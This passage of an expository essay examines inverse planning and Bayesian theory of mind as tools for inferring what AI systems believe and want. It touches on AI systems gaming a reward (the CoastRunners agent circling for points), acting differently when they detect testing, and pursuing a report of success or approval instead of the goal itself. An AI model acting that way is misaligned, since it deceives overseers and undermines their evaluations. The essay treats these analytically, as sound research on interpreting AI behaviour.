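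If r(M,O) is 0.78, the figure for beliefs, and r(O,T) is 0.6, a value invented for illustration, the correlation between the model and the truth could be as low as about −0.03. The model could therefore agree with observers as well as BToM does and still have no correlation with what agents believe. There is no particular reason to expect this worst case, in which the model matches people mostly where they are wrong, but only a comparison with the truth can rule it out.

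Any success people have in inferring one another's beliefs and desires may depend on shared bodies, needs and upbringing, which don't help with an AI system that has none of them. The case for inverse planning would be stronger if it could recover the credences and utilities that designers had set in artificial agents, especially agents that plan differently from how the model assumes. A trained system is harder to check because nobody wrote down its credences, but the interpreter can still use the attributed beliefs and desires to predict what it will do in new situations.

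In those situations, the agent's beliefs have to affect what it does. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that infers agents' beliefs and desires from their movements and predicts where they are going. A version without the belief component predicted their goals almost exactly as well, and slightly better at several points along the path. In each episode the agents believed that at most five of 24 places were closed, so their beliefs seldom affected where they went. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that the attributed beliefs are correct.

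A better test would change the system's evidence and check whether its behaviour changes as the attribution predicts. In the example with two trucks, an agent that wants M goes to look with probability 0.968 if its credence that M is there is 0.9, and with probability 0.198 if its credence is 0.1. Suppose an interpreter attributes the desire for M and a credence of 0.9 to a system, then gives it news that should lower its credence to 0.1. Over many trials, the system should go to look about a fifth as often as before. If it goes just as often, that counts against the attribution, even if the attribution seemed natural to people who watched the first walk.

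## The assumption that the agent is roughly rational

If the rationality parameter β is 0.5, bad news should cut the probability of looking from 0.968 to 0.198. If β is 0.05, the same news should cut it only from 0.584 to 0.465, and an interpreter would need many trials to notice the change. Because β specifies how reliably the agent picks the better action, it also determines how much an observer can learn from any one action.

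### What β does to an inference

The table shows the two-truck example with three values of β. The priors are equal, as before, and in every column the observer sees the agent walk round the building to look for M.

| Worth of M | Credence that M is there | Posterior at β = 0.5 | Posterior at β = 0.05 | Posterior at β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.689 | 0.300 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.239 | 0.309 |
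| 0 | 0.9 | 0.085 | 0.231 | 0.339 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.231 | 0.339 |

At β = 0.05 the agent chooses almost at random, so looking is weak evidence, and the probability that it wants M is 0.54 instead of 0.83. At β = 0 its choices would not depend on its beliefs or desires, and all four posteriors would stay at 0.25. A negative β describes an agent that tends to choose the worse action. If such an agent goes to look, looking was probably the worse action given what it believes and wants, so the probability that it does not want M rises to 0.68.

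The meaning of β depends on the unit of utility. At β = 0.5, an advantage of 2, the utility lost by walking round the building once, gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better action. Multiplying every utility by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the odds unchanged, because the softmax rule depends only on the product of β and utility. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's utilities from its behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that an agent whose β differs from the one the observer assumes behaves exactly like an agent with the assumed β and rescaled utilities. An agent that seems careless may therefore be careful but nearly indifferent to the outcome.

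Some noise in the agent's choices helps the observer. An observer who knows β can infer how strongly an agent prefers one option to another from how often it mistakenly picks the one it likes less. If the agent never errs, its choices show only which option it prefers. For this reason, the method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does not cover perfectly reliable agents.

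### Errors that repeat

With a positive β, the softmax choice rule always gives the better of two actions a higher probability, so it cannot describe an agent that reliably makes the same mistake.

Suppose an agent wants M and has credence 0.9 that M is behind the building, but considers only the utility of its next step. Eating at K has an immediate utility of 10 and walking has a utility of −2, so the agent eats at K every day. An observer who assumes softmax noise with β = 0.5 gives each meal a probability of 0.032 if the agent wants M and is confident of finding it, and 0.881 if it does not want M. If the agent begins each day with the same credence, three meals lower the posterior of the first hypothesis, which is true, from 0.25 to about 1 in 56,000. The probability that the agent does not want M rises to 0.73, and further days make the observer more confident in this false conclusion.

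Estimating β from the same behaviour does not help. If the agent wants M and is confident, the best-fitting non-negative β is 0, which gives each meal a probability of one half. If the agent does not want M, a large β makes the meals almost certain. A negative β would make the true desire consistent with the meals, but it would also predict that the agent, standing next to M, usually walks back to K.

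People make some errors repeatedly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats deviations from the best action as noise could predict this person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports short-sighted choices of the same kind in agents built on language models. The agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The researchers kept the language model fixed and varied only how the agent chose its steps. They constructed "myopic traps", steps that score best at the time but lead to a worse part of the network. Agents that always took the highest-scoring step and agents that kept several high-scoring paths open both often chose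 the trap at their first decision, and they could rarely undo the error. An observer who assumed softmax noise would tend to conclude that these agents wanted whatever lay beyond the trap. The researchers attribute the failure to choosing one step at a time, so the same language model might not show it when combined with a better search.

Other evidence points to less regular errors. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides language models' errors into bias, the part that recurs when a model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. On two sets of exam-style questions, variance made up a larger share of the error when the questions required longer reasoning. On the questions with the longest reasoning, that share was also larger for larger models. Variance alone does not show that softmax noise is a good model of these errors, because softmax noise also requires errors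 to be rarer when they lose the agent more utility. Exam questions also provide only indirect evidence of how a system plans.

### Planners with a known bias

If a mistake has a pattern, the interpreter can build the pattern into the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full utility and k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth 55 today, so the agent takes $100 now. But it values $110 in 31 days at 3.44 and $100 in 30 days at 3.23, so it plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes its mind on day 30 and takes the $100.

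In one example, an agent called Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. If she wanted doughnuts, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Hyperbolic discounting explains her behaviour, because she preferred the café from a distance but preferred the immediate pleasure of a doughnut once she reached the shop. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

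The difference between Alice and Beth lies in how each predicts her own later choices. In slightly simplified notation, the value of an action a in state s, evaluated at delay d, is:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent expects to take there, and E[...] is the average over the possibilities. When Alice and Beth reach the next state, both will choose with the delay reset to 0. Beth, a Sophisticated agent, expects this. Alice, whom Evans and colleagues call a Naive agent, expects to choose a′ as she would now, with the delay still at d + 1.

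The observer's hypothesis now includes the agent's credences, utilities, type of planner, discount strength and noise. From Alice's walk, the observer infers that she is either very noisy or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. A softmax observer would have attributed the detour to noise, but here it is evidence of how strong her preferences are.

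Adding a bias to the model can reverse the preference it infers. In another test, an agent eats doughnuts on two days and goes to the café on one, taking Beth's longer route. The model that allows for time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and a higher probability if its prior makes strong noise less likely. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Of the 50 people who judged the same episodes, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, but with a reported margin of 7 points, their answers are also consistent with an even split.

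The result shows that the inferred preferences depend heavily on the planner. But this agent, like the food-truck student, had no real preference to check the inference against, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement. They also took the bias from research on human temptation, so an interpreter would need separate evidence that an AI system discounts in this way before using the same planner for it.

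### Planners that stop searching early

Planning takes effort, and an agent that cuts it short will make mistakes even if it resists temptation. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that wants a blue gem in a maze of locked doors. The agent uses its first key on the nearest door towards the gem without first collecting two other keys it needs, and can then no longer reach the gem.

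The modeled agent searches for a plan until it has explored a certain number of states, which varies at random. It chooses each state s to explore with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. The agent then follows the partial plan it has found, and searches again when it finishes that plan or something unexpected happens. Because the randomness is in the planning rather than in each action, one bad plan can produce a series of connected mistakes.

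To infer the goal, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues devised *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), which works as follows:

1. The observer draws many hypotheses, called particles, from the prior over goals. Each particle has a goal, an empty plan and the same weight.
2. At each step, the observer extends every particle. If a particle's plan already covers the current state, it keeps the plan. Otherwise it draws a new search budget and plans further towards its goal.
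3. The observer compares the state that each particle predicts with the state it sees, and multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of that observation.
4. If a few particles come to hold most of the weight, the observer copies the heavy ones and discards the light ones. It can then revise some of them, by trying a goal close to where the agent is now or by replanning from the point where the particle's path left the observed one. A standard acceptance test, the Metropolis-Hastings rule, prevents these revisions from distorting the posterior.
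5. The posterior probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal.

The usual softmax method requires the observer to compute a complete plan for every goal in advance, but SIPS does not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two versions of the softmax method, an ordinary one with limited time to compute and one that received the agent's full path beforehand to guide its computation. The table gives the proportion of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first once the agent had completed three quarters of its path.

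| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Softmax observer | Softmax observer given the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Detecting attacks on servers | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

In 2020, SIPS was much faster than the ordinary softmax observer, averaging 0.86 seconds per step on the doors task against 154. But the softmax observer's scores of 0.33 with three goals and 0.05 with twenty are what guessing would give, because its computation had not converged. They are therefore weak evidence about whether softmax noise is a bad description of the agent. The softmax version that was given the path in advance scored higher than SIPS on all four tasks at this stage, although SIPS had been ahead on three of them after a quarter of the path.

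Better evidence for the limited planner comes from a test in which an agent picks up one key, then turns back for another. Eight people judged the agent's goal as it moved. After the agent had turned back, the softmax observer still rated the yellow gem as more likely, because it treats undoing earlier steps as fairly probable random noise. SIPS switched to the blue gem, as people did. Across ten paths, SIPS's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.51 for the softmax observer's.

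Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the goals of their artificial agents, so they could compare the inferences with the truth, which was impossible with the food-truck animations. The comparison favoured SIPS because the flawed paths came from the same kind of planner that it assumes. On paths made by five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of cases on the doors task and 73 per cent on the blocks task. Its score on the doors task fell from 0.73 to 0.53 when agents gave up searching sooner than SIPS assumed, and its score on the blocks task fell from 0.87 to 0.43 when agents judged distance to the goal more crudely. SIPS also chose from a short list of goals and did not infer credences.

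In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) later used a language model to translate written descriptions of such scenes into code for a similar planner. The combination predicted people's judgements better than a language model alone. This makes inverse planning easier to apply to behaviour described in words, but its conclusions still depend on its designers' choice of planner.

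### One policy, many planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of behaviour is enough to reveal both the planner and the utilities.

They assume that the observer knows how the environment works and knows the agent's whole *policy*, the rule that specifies its action in every state. This is more information than any real observer has. A *planner* is any function that takes a utility function and produces a policy, so all of the agent's biases and limitations belong to its planner. A planner and a utility function are *compatible* with a policy if the planner produces that policy from that utility function.

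Their first theorem is that for any policy and any utility function, some planner produces that policy when given that utility function. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores its input and always produces that policy. So behaviour alone, however much of it the observer sees, cannot rule out any utility function.

Such a planner is absurd, but a prior that favours simpler explanations is not enough to exclude absurd ones, because some very strange explanations are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, as their measure of simplicity. The table applies these explanations to an agent that goes looking for M because it wants Mexican food.

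| Planner | Utility function | What this means for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces the observed policy | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and looks for M automatically |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate utility | 1 for each action in the policy, 0 for any other | It wants to take each step for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate utility | −1 for each action in the policy, 0 for any other | It dislikes each step and always does what it dislikes most |
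| The true planner, modified to reverse any utilities it receives | The true utilities with their signs reversed | It hates Mexican food and plans skilfully to get it |

The first three are *degenerate* pairs, in which either the planner or the utility function alone encodes the policy. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its utility function yields the policy, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Adding a few instructions to that shortest program gives a program for any of the three degenerate pairs, so all three are close to the minimum length. The fourth pair adds only two minus signs to the true pair, so the two have nearly the same complexity.

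Two pairs that are nearly equal in complexity can still differ greatly in probability. A common simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit of program, so a difference of ten bits gives odds of about a thousand to one. The prior could therefore strongly favour the true pair over its reversal. But program lengths depend on the programming language, and another reasonable language could favour the reversal, so an interpreter who relied on these odds would be relying on an arbitrary choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that counting a program's running time as part of its complexity would not remove the problem.

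They also argue that the true pair for a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones, since it must specify the exact strength of every bias. This part is a conjecture, and it may not hold for every AI system. If a program explicitly searches for ways to maximise a stated objective, the shortest description of its policy may be that search together with that objective. The true pair would then be as simple as the degenerate pairs, but this is not guaranteed for a trained neural network.

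All compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, so an interpreter who only wants to predict the agent as it is can use any of them. The choice matters to someone who wants to help the agent, or to know what it would do if it planned better. With a better planner, an agent that wants Mexican food would find M more efficiently, while one that hates it but plans perversely would start to avoid M. An interpreter could test this by giving an AI system more time to compute. The theorem still applies to the larger policy that includes this new behaviour, but the perverse explanation now requires a planner that gets better at working against the agent's desires as its resources grow. An interpreter willing to assume that planners do not work like that can reject that explanation.

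### Assumptions that could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they specify what counts as roughly rational or which desires are likely, and no amount of observation can establish them. Charity is one example. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions of this kind, since they often agree about one another's desires and mistakes. An interpreter needs a better reason to apply these assumptions to an AI system than that they work among people.

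One candidate is to assume competence. Training tends to keep whatever succeeds, so an observer can reasonably assume a high β on tasks that resemble the training and on which the system performs well. But success can only be judged relative to a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. An observer who assumed that it wanted to finish would think it planned terribly, while one who knew how the game awarded points would see that it planned well. Developers usually know what training rewarded, which helps here. Assuming that the system will want the same thing in new situations is riskier, so an interpreter should treat that as a hypothesis to test.

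A second approach is to measure the planner on tasks where the goal is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies that used such tasks to estimate either β or people's beliefs about how their actions affect the world. The paper's own method skips the planner and trains a model to infer utilities directly from behaviour, using examples in which both are known. The paper proves that with enough data this method approaches the best possible Bayesian estimate, even for very poor plans, provided the behaviour comes from the same distribution in training and in use.

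This approach suits AI systems well, because a researcher can give a system thousands of assigned goals and record how it fails. An agent that falls into myopic traps when instructed to find M would probably also do so when no one has assigned it a goal. This inference might fail if the system plans differently for assigned goals than for goals it acquired in training, or behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested. But a researcher can check for these differences, which is not possible with the bare assumption that the agent is rational.

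The interpreter can also look inside the system. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player calls a bet. She may want money, in which case her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob, in which case her algorithm estimates that chance from his confidence and calls if it is below one half. Both algorithms can produce the same call, but reading the one she uses would show what she wants if its variables represent what their names suggest. A neural network has no named variables, so researchers must first work out what its internal states represent, which is itself a problem of interpretation.

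A wrong assumption about the planner can be worse than none, because it produces confident errors. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that if the assumed planner is wrong, the inferred utilities are almost always wrong too. Assuming softmax noise is safe in a limited sense, because with enough data it still identifies the best actions if the agent takes the best action more often than any other. The agent that eats at K every day does not meet this condition. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite work by Hong and colleagues showing that when actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed planner can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred utilities.

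*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a more reassuring result, that the learned utilities carry over to new environments about as well as the agent's own behaviour does. It assumes that in every environment considered, the agent acts like a softmax planner with utilities close to the true ones. This assumption holds for an agent that is slightly wrong about how much it likes M, but not for one that looks only one step ahead, because the utilities that would explain its behaviour change with the layout.

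### When an error needs no reason

A richer planner can recast almost any mistake as a sensible choice by a limited or biased agent, and at some point this no longer explains the mistake. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare the problem of explaining language models' odd behaviour to a long-running debate in the social sciences over whether to call strange practices in other cultures irrational. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed in response, which allow for different kinds of explanation. They argue that these approaches also help to identify behaviour that is better explained without appeal to the system's reasons.

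The comparison is helpful because interpreters of other cultures have often called a practice irrational when they had missed a belief or purpose behind it. It is easy to make the same mistake about the CoastRunners agent. But social scientists can assume that the people they study have beliefs and purposes, even if a given practice does not express them. It is unclear whether a language model has either, so there is less reason to keep searching for a hidden purpose when the first few guesses fail.

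One practical test is to see what makes the error go away. Suppose an agent always turns left at the first junction, and its instructions list "left" before "right". If it turns right after learning that M is on the right, its beliefs and desires affect the choice. If it still turns left after learning this, even when a great deal depends on the choice, but turns right once the two words are swapped, then the word order explains the turn. Explaining the turn by a preference for going left would wrongly predict that the agent still turns left after the swap. A short-sighted planner falls between these cases. It ignores a large benefit two steps away but responds when the same benefit is one step away, so its errors still depend on what it wants.

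If word order explains a choice, an interpreter should either leave that choice out of the evidence about the agent's desires or add the effect of word order to the likelihood. A separate test has to show this effect, because when no hypothesis explains an action, the hypothesis space may just be too small, as with the walks that Baker and colleagues left out.

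## Where the hypotheses and priors come from

Bayes' rule can only compare the hypotheses an interpreter has listed, so the calculation for Harold could never have shown that he was returning a book. The two-truck example has the same weakness. Suppose an agent might also walk round the building to collect a parcel, and that such an agent goes round with probability 0.9 whatever it thinks about M. If the interpreter gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.05 and divides the rest equally among the original four, seeing the agent go round raises the parcel hypothesis to 0.12. The probability that the agent wants M is then 0.73 instead of 0.83. An interpreter who never thought of the parcel would spread that 0.12 over the other hypotheses, mostly those in which the agent wants M.

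Baker and colleagues wrote the possible worlds and goals for BToM by hand and gave them roughly uniform priors. For a student looking for lunch at food trucks that park in two spots, a short list covers most of what matters. Such a list is much harder to write for an AI system that can browse the web and run programs, and searching a longer list soon takes too much computation.

### How fast the list grows

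To list the possible beliefs, the interpreter has to choose how finely to divide the agent's credences. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, split the agent's probability into k equal units and consider every way of distributing them over n worlds. The number of possible beliefs is:

(n + k − 1)! / (k! × (n − 1)!)

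If the far parking spot holds L, M or nothing, and credences go up in steps of 0.1, then n is 3, k is 10 and there are 66 possible beliefs. The interpreter must combine each belief with each set of utilities. The table uses seven possible utilities for each goal, as in the 2011 version of BToM.

| Possible worlds | Goals | Step in credence | Beliefs | Sets of utilities | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
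| 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 66 | 343 | 22,638 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.01 | 5,151 | 343 | about 1.8 million |
| 3 | 6 | 0.1 | 66 | 117,649 | about 7.8 million |
| 24 | 3 | 0.1 | about 93 million | 343 | about 32 billion |

The last row has as many worlds as the food-cart experiment, which was a very small setting. Ten independent yes-or-no facts make 1,024 worlds.

Ying and colleagues kept their list of hypotheses short. Their model, LaBToM, tracks a player in a maze who wants one of four gems and may need keys hidden in boxes. Each hypothesis combines a gem, an actual arrangement of the keys, and the player's initial belief about that arrangement. With k set to 3, three possible arrangements allow 10 beliefs and give 120 hypotheses, while nine arrangements allow 165 beliefs and give 5,940. Their program took 0.1 seconds per action with 120 hypotheses, the smallest total they report, and up to 20 seconds with 5,940,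 the largest.

The short list limits the player's initial credence in any statement to 0, one third, two thirds or 1, because there are only three units to distribute. Ying and colleagues fitted the minimum credence for various words to people's ratings, and got 0.70 for "likely", 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "certain". At the start of the maze, only a credence of 1 meets any of these minimums, so the model cannot distinguish a player who thinks a red key is likely to be in box 1 from one who is certain of it. Its ratings still agree fairly well with people's, so that agreement is no evidence that it could recover a credence of 0.9.

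LaBToM also saves time on planning by finding the shortest route to the gem in each possible world, as if the player knew which world it was in, and averaging the lengths, weighted by the player's credences. This ignores the value of gathering information, so the student's trip to a window to look for a truck, which made sense in the original BToM, would count as a mistake.

If the list of hypotheses is too long to go through, a program can draw a sample from the prior, as the particle method for short-sighted planners does. The prior then also affects which hypotheses are considered, since one with a very low prior may never be sampled.

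### What the prior decides

The first row below repeats the two-truck result for equal priors, after the agent has gone to look for M. Each of the other rows changes one prior, with the agent's belief and desire treated as independent in the prior.

| Prior: high credence | Prior: wants M | Posterior: high credence | Posterior: wants M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
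| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Changing the prior for the high credence from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers its posterior from 0.77 to 0.28, but the posterior for wanting M only from 0.83 to 0.70. So an interpreter who doesn't know what the agent believed can still infer something about what it wants, provided the prior for the desire is reasonable. The last row shows the effect of changing the prior for the desire instead.

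Observing more behaviour reduces the effect of the prior if the hypotheses predict different behaviour. Suppose the agent starts three separate days with the same credence and goes to look each time. The posterior for the high credence is 0.99 if its prior was 0.5 and 0.91 if its prior was 0.1, so two interpreters who disagreed strongly about the first walk now nearly agree.

Other disagreements never shrink. For any two hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives:

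P(h₁ | d) / P(h₂ | d) = [P(d | h₁) / P(d | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

If both hypotheses make the behaviour equally probable, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. This is why Harold's walk on Sunday morning left the odds between hope and desperation at ten to one.

Even a uniform prior reflects the interpreter's choices, because it depends on how they list the hypotheses. BToM's utilities run from −20 to 100 in steps of 20, so a uniform prior gives a probability of 5/7 that the student gets something positive from eating at a given truck. If the same steps ran from −100 to 100, the probability would be 5/11. Dividing up the worlds differently has a similar effect. A uniform prior over beliefs about L, M and nothing gives M an average credence of one third. If the interpreter splits "nothing" into "an empty spot" and "a spot with a delivery van in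 it", the average falls to one quarter without any new evidence about the student.

People's judgements don't settle which uniform prior to use either. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had 100 people watch a player who knew where the keys were, and rate statements about the player's beliefs. One uniform prior makes every arrangement of keys equally likely. If there is one key in one of three boxes, the statement that the player believes it is in box 1 or box 2 then has a prior probability of 0.67, because it holds in two of the three arrangements. Another uniform prior gives every statement a probability of 0.5. The model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.92 when statements started at 0.5 and 0.86 when arrangements were equally likely.

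It would be a mistake to copy people here, because an interpreter who wants to predict what the player will do next needs one consistent set of probabilities. The rule that better fits people's judgments sets a new prior for each question. If the statements about box 1, box 2 and box 3 all start at 0.5, their probabilities add up to 1.5, which is impossible when there is one key and the player knows where it is. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* suggests that people call a belief likely only when they have some evidence for it, which is a sensible way to talk.

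The choice of prior mattered less once the player had seen something. In LaBToM, making all worlds and beliefs equally likely, instead of starting each statement at a probability of 0.5, lowered the correlation for the player's initial beliefs from 0.80 to 0.71. The correlation for beliefs at the time of the question hardly changed, from 0.81 to 0.82. A player who has just opened an empty box believes that it is empty, whatever the observer assumed beforehand. Interpreters of AI systems could depend less on the prior by inferring a system's beliefs just after it has received clear evidence, but they would have to assume that it noticed the evidence and updated correctly.

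### Grounds for a prior about an AI system

An observer has less experience with AI systems than with students and libraries, but can draw on records of how people built these systems and what they asked them to do.

The system's instructions are the most direct guide to what it will pursue. If an operator has told an agent to find M, the interpreter can reasonably assign a high prior to the agent wanting to find it. But the instruction is consistent with several desires, including reaching M, producing a report that it has reached M, and getting the operator's approval. These desires usually lead to the same actions, but they lead to different ones when M is missing. An interpreter who gives "follows its instructions" a prior of 0.9 without separating these desires leaves out the most important question, which is which of them the agent has.

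Training reward also narrows the list, but it cannot distinguish between two desires that would have earned the same reward. The name of a task can mislead too, as in the boat-racing example. An interpreter can also count evidence twice. If the training episodes favour one hypothesis by ten to one, using them to set the prior and then again as observed behaviour gives odds of a hundred to one.

The text a system learned from is more useful as a guide to its beliefs. If that text nearly always places M behind the building, a good first guess is that the system has a high credence that M is there. But people rarely write down what everyone knows, and they often write things they don't believe, in fiction, jokes and arguments for the other side, so how often a claim appears in the text is a poor estimate of the system's credence in it. A more recent statement in the system's context may also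 have overridden what it learned in training.

Models similar to the agent are good evidence about how it plans. If earlier versions made the same short-sighted choices, the interpreter should expect them from the new version. Similar models are weaker evidence about beliefs and desires, because somebody had to infer those too. If the same interpreter used the same prior to infer the beliefs and desires of twenty earlier versions, the results are not twenty independent confirmations. Systems with goals assigned by a researcher are better evidence, if they adopted those goals.

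An interpreter who cannot choose among these grounds can report the result for several priors. In the two-truck example, priors between 0.1 and 0.9 on the high credence give posteriors from 0.28 to 0.97. Reporting 0.77 alone would greatly overstate how much can be inferred about the agent's credence from a single walk. The same priors put the probability that the agent wants M between 0.70 and 0.88, a narrower and more useful range.

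### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Nobody can list the hypotheses for every situation in advance, so several groups use language models for part of the work. The models' role ranges from translating a sentence to doing nearly all of the calculation.

*AutoToM* uses a language model, GPT-4o, to supply both the hypotheses and the probabilities. Its input is a story and a multiple-choice question. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. GPT-4o extracts the facts stated in the story and proposes a few values for each unknown, such as what Kavya saw, believes and wants. It also estimates every probability the calculation needs, including how likely she is to use the roses if she believes they are damaged. The program drops very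 improbable hypotheses and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

The program then decides whether its model of Kavya is good enough, using the score:

U = −H − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

H is the *entropy* of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The first model left out Kavya's action and gave each answer a probability of 0.5, so U was −0.733. This was below the cut-off of −0.693, so the program added her action and her goal. The new model gave a probability of 0.97 that she believed the roses were fresh. U increased to −0.195, and the program stopped.

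This score rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct, so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.97 would have scored just as well. With three mental variables and two possible answers, the program stops once either answer reaches about 0.67. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it keeps adding variables and earlier events that might favor one answer. That is reasonable for an exam question, which always has an answer, but an interpreter of an AI system will sometimes need to stop at 0.5.

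The method averaged 80.9 per cent correct on five sets of such questions, compared with 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o answering directly. Much of the improvement came from harder material. Accuracy rose from 82.4 to 86.9 per cent on short stories like Kavya's, and from 44.0 to 75.5 per cent on a test about people searching an apartment for objects. Each question took about 30 calls to the language model. *AutoToM* acknowledges that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, gives inaccurate probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, and leaves out relevant variables.

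LAIP, the method in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), divides the work more simply. A language model writes 20 hypotheses about an agent's preferences. At each step, it estimates the probability of each available action under each hypothesis, given the agent's situation. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

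The main test of LAIP resembles the food-truck walk. An agent passes a Chinese restaurant and a Mexican one, finds that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The natural conclusion is that it likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. Each hypothesis started at 5 per cent. LAIP with GPT-4o raised this one to 48.4 per cent, while GPT-4o gave it 1.2 per cent when asked for the probabilities directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, LAIP gave the same hypothesis 0.3 per cent and moved much of the probability to explanations such as choosing at random. Including random choice among the hypotheses is a good precaution, because without it the method might attribute senseless behaviour to a preference.

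Gelpí and colleagues also compared seven language models on ten such paths, using the same hypotheses for each. When GPT-4o supplied the probabilities, the results had a correlation of 0.94 with those of a hand-written Bayesian observer. The correlation was at least 0.55 for each of the other models. The arithmetic was identical, so the differences come from the probabilities each language model assigned to the agent's actions. When the language models had to do the arithmetic as well, only three of the seven produced results that correlated significantly with the Bayesian observer's.

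Gelpí and colleagues' last study comes closer to interpreting an AI system, because its agent, Alice, was a character played by the language model Gemma 2. The researchers knew her food preferences, and LAIP had to infer them from four meal choices. In three, illness or a lack of options kept her from the foods she liked, and in the fourth she picked Thai food. LAIP gave a total probability of 0.37 to the two hypotheses that matched her preferences, for Thai and Indian food. GPT-4o, when asked directly, gave them 0.05 and mostly concluded that she liked plain or comforting food.

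This test successfully recovered known desires from a language model's behaviour, but it covered only one character and four meals. Alice described her choices in free text, so the program scored each description's similarity to six actions that LAIP had predicted, then used a softmax to turn the scores into weights. If that softmax has no extra scaling, a description that perfectly matches one predicted action and has no similarity to the other five gives the match a weight of only 0.35. An action unlike any of the six would still be treated as a mixture of them, so a list of actions, like a list of desires, can be too short.

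*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* uses a language model mainly to score actions. The input is a video and a description of someone searching an apartment, plus two hypotheses about the person's goal and belief. A program converts the scene into symbols, and a language model with up to 405 billion parameters estimates how probable each action is under each hypothesis. The program adds the log probability ratios across all steps, includes a term for how the belief changed, and picks the hypothesis with the higher total.

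Large language models know a lot about households but are less good at predicting the next move in this simulator. The researchers therefore trained a small language model on 1,000 simulated videos with known goals and beliefs, and used it to correct the large one:

P(a) ∝ P_large(a) × P_trained(a) / P_untrained(a)

The last two terms are the small model's probabilities for the action after and before this training. Suppose the large model gives opening a cabinet a probability of 0.2, and training has raised the small model's probability from 0.3 to 0.6. After correction and rescaling, the large model's probability rises to 0.47.

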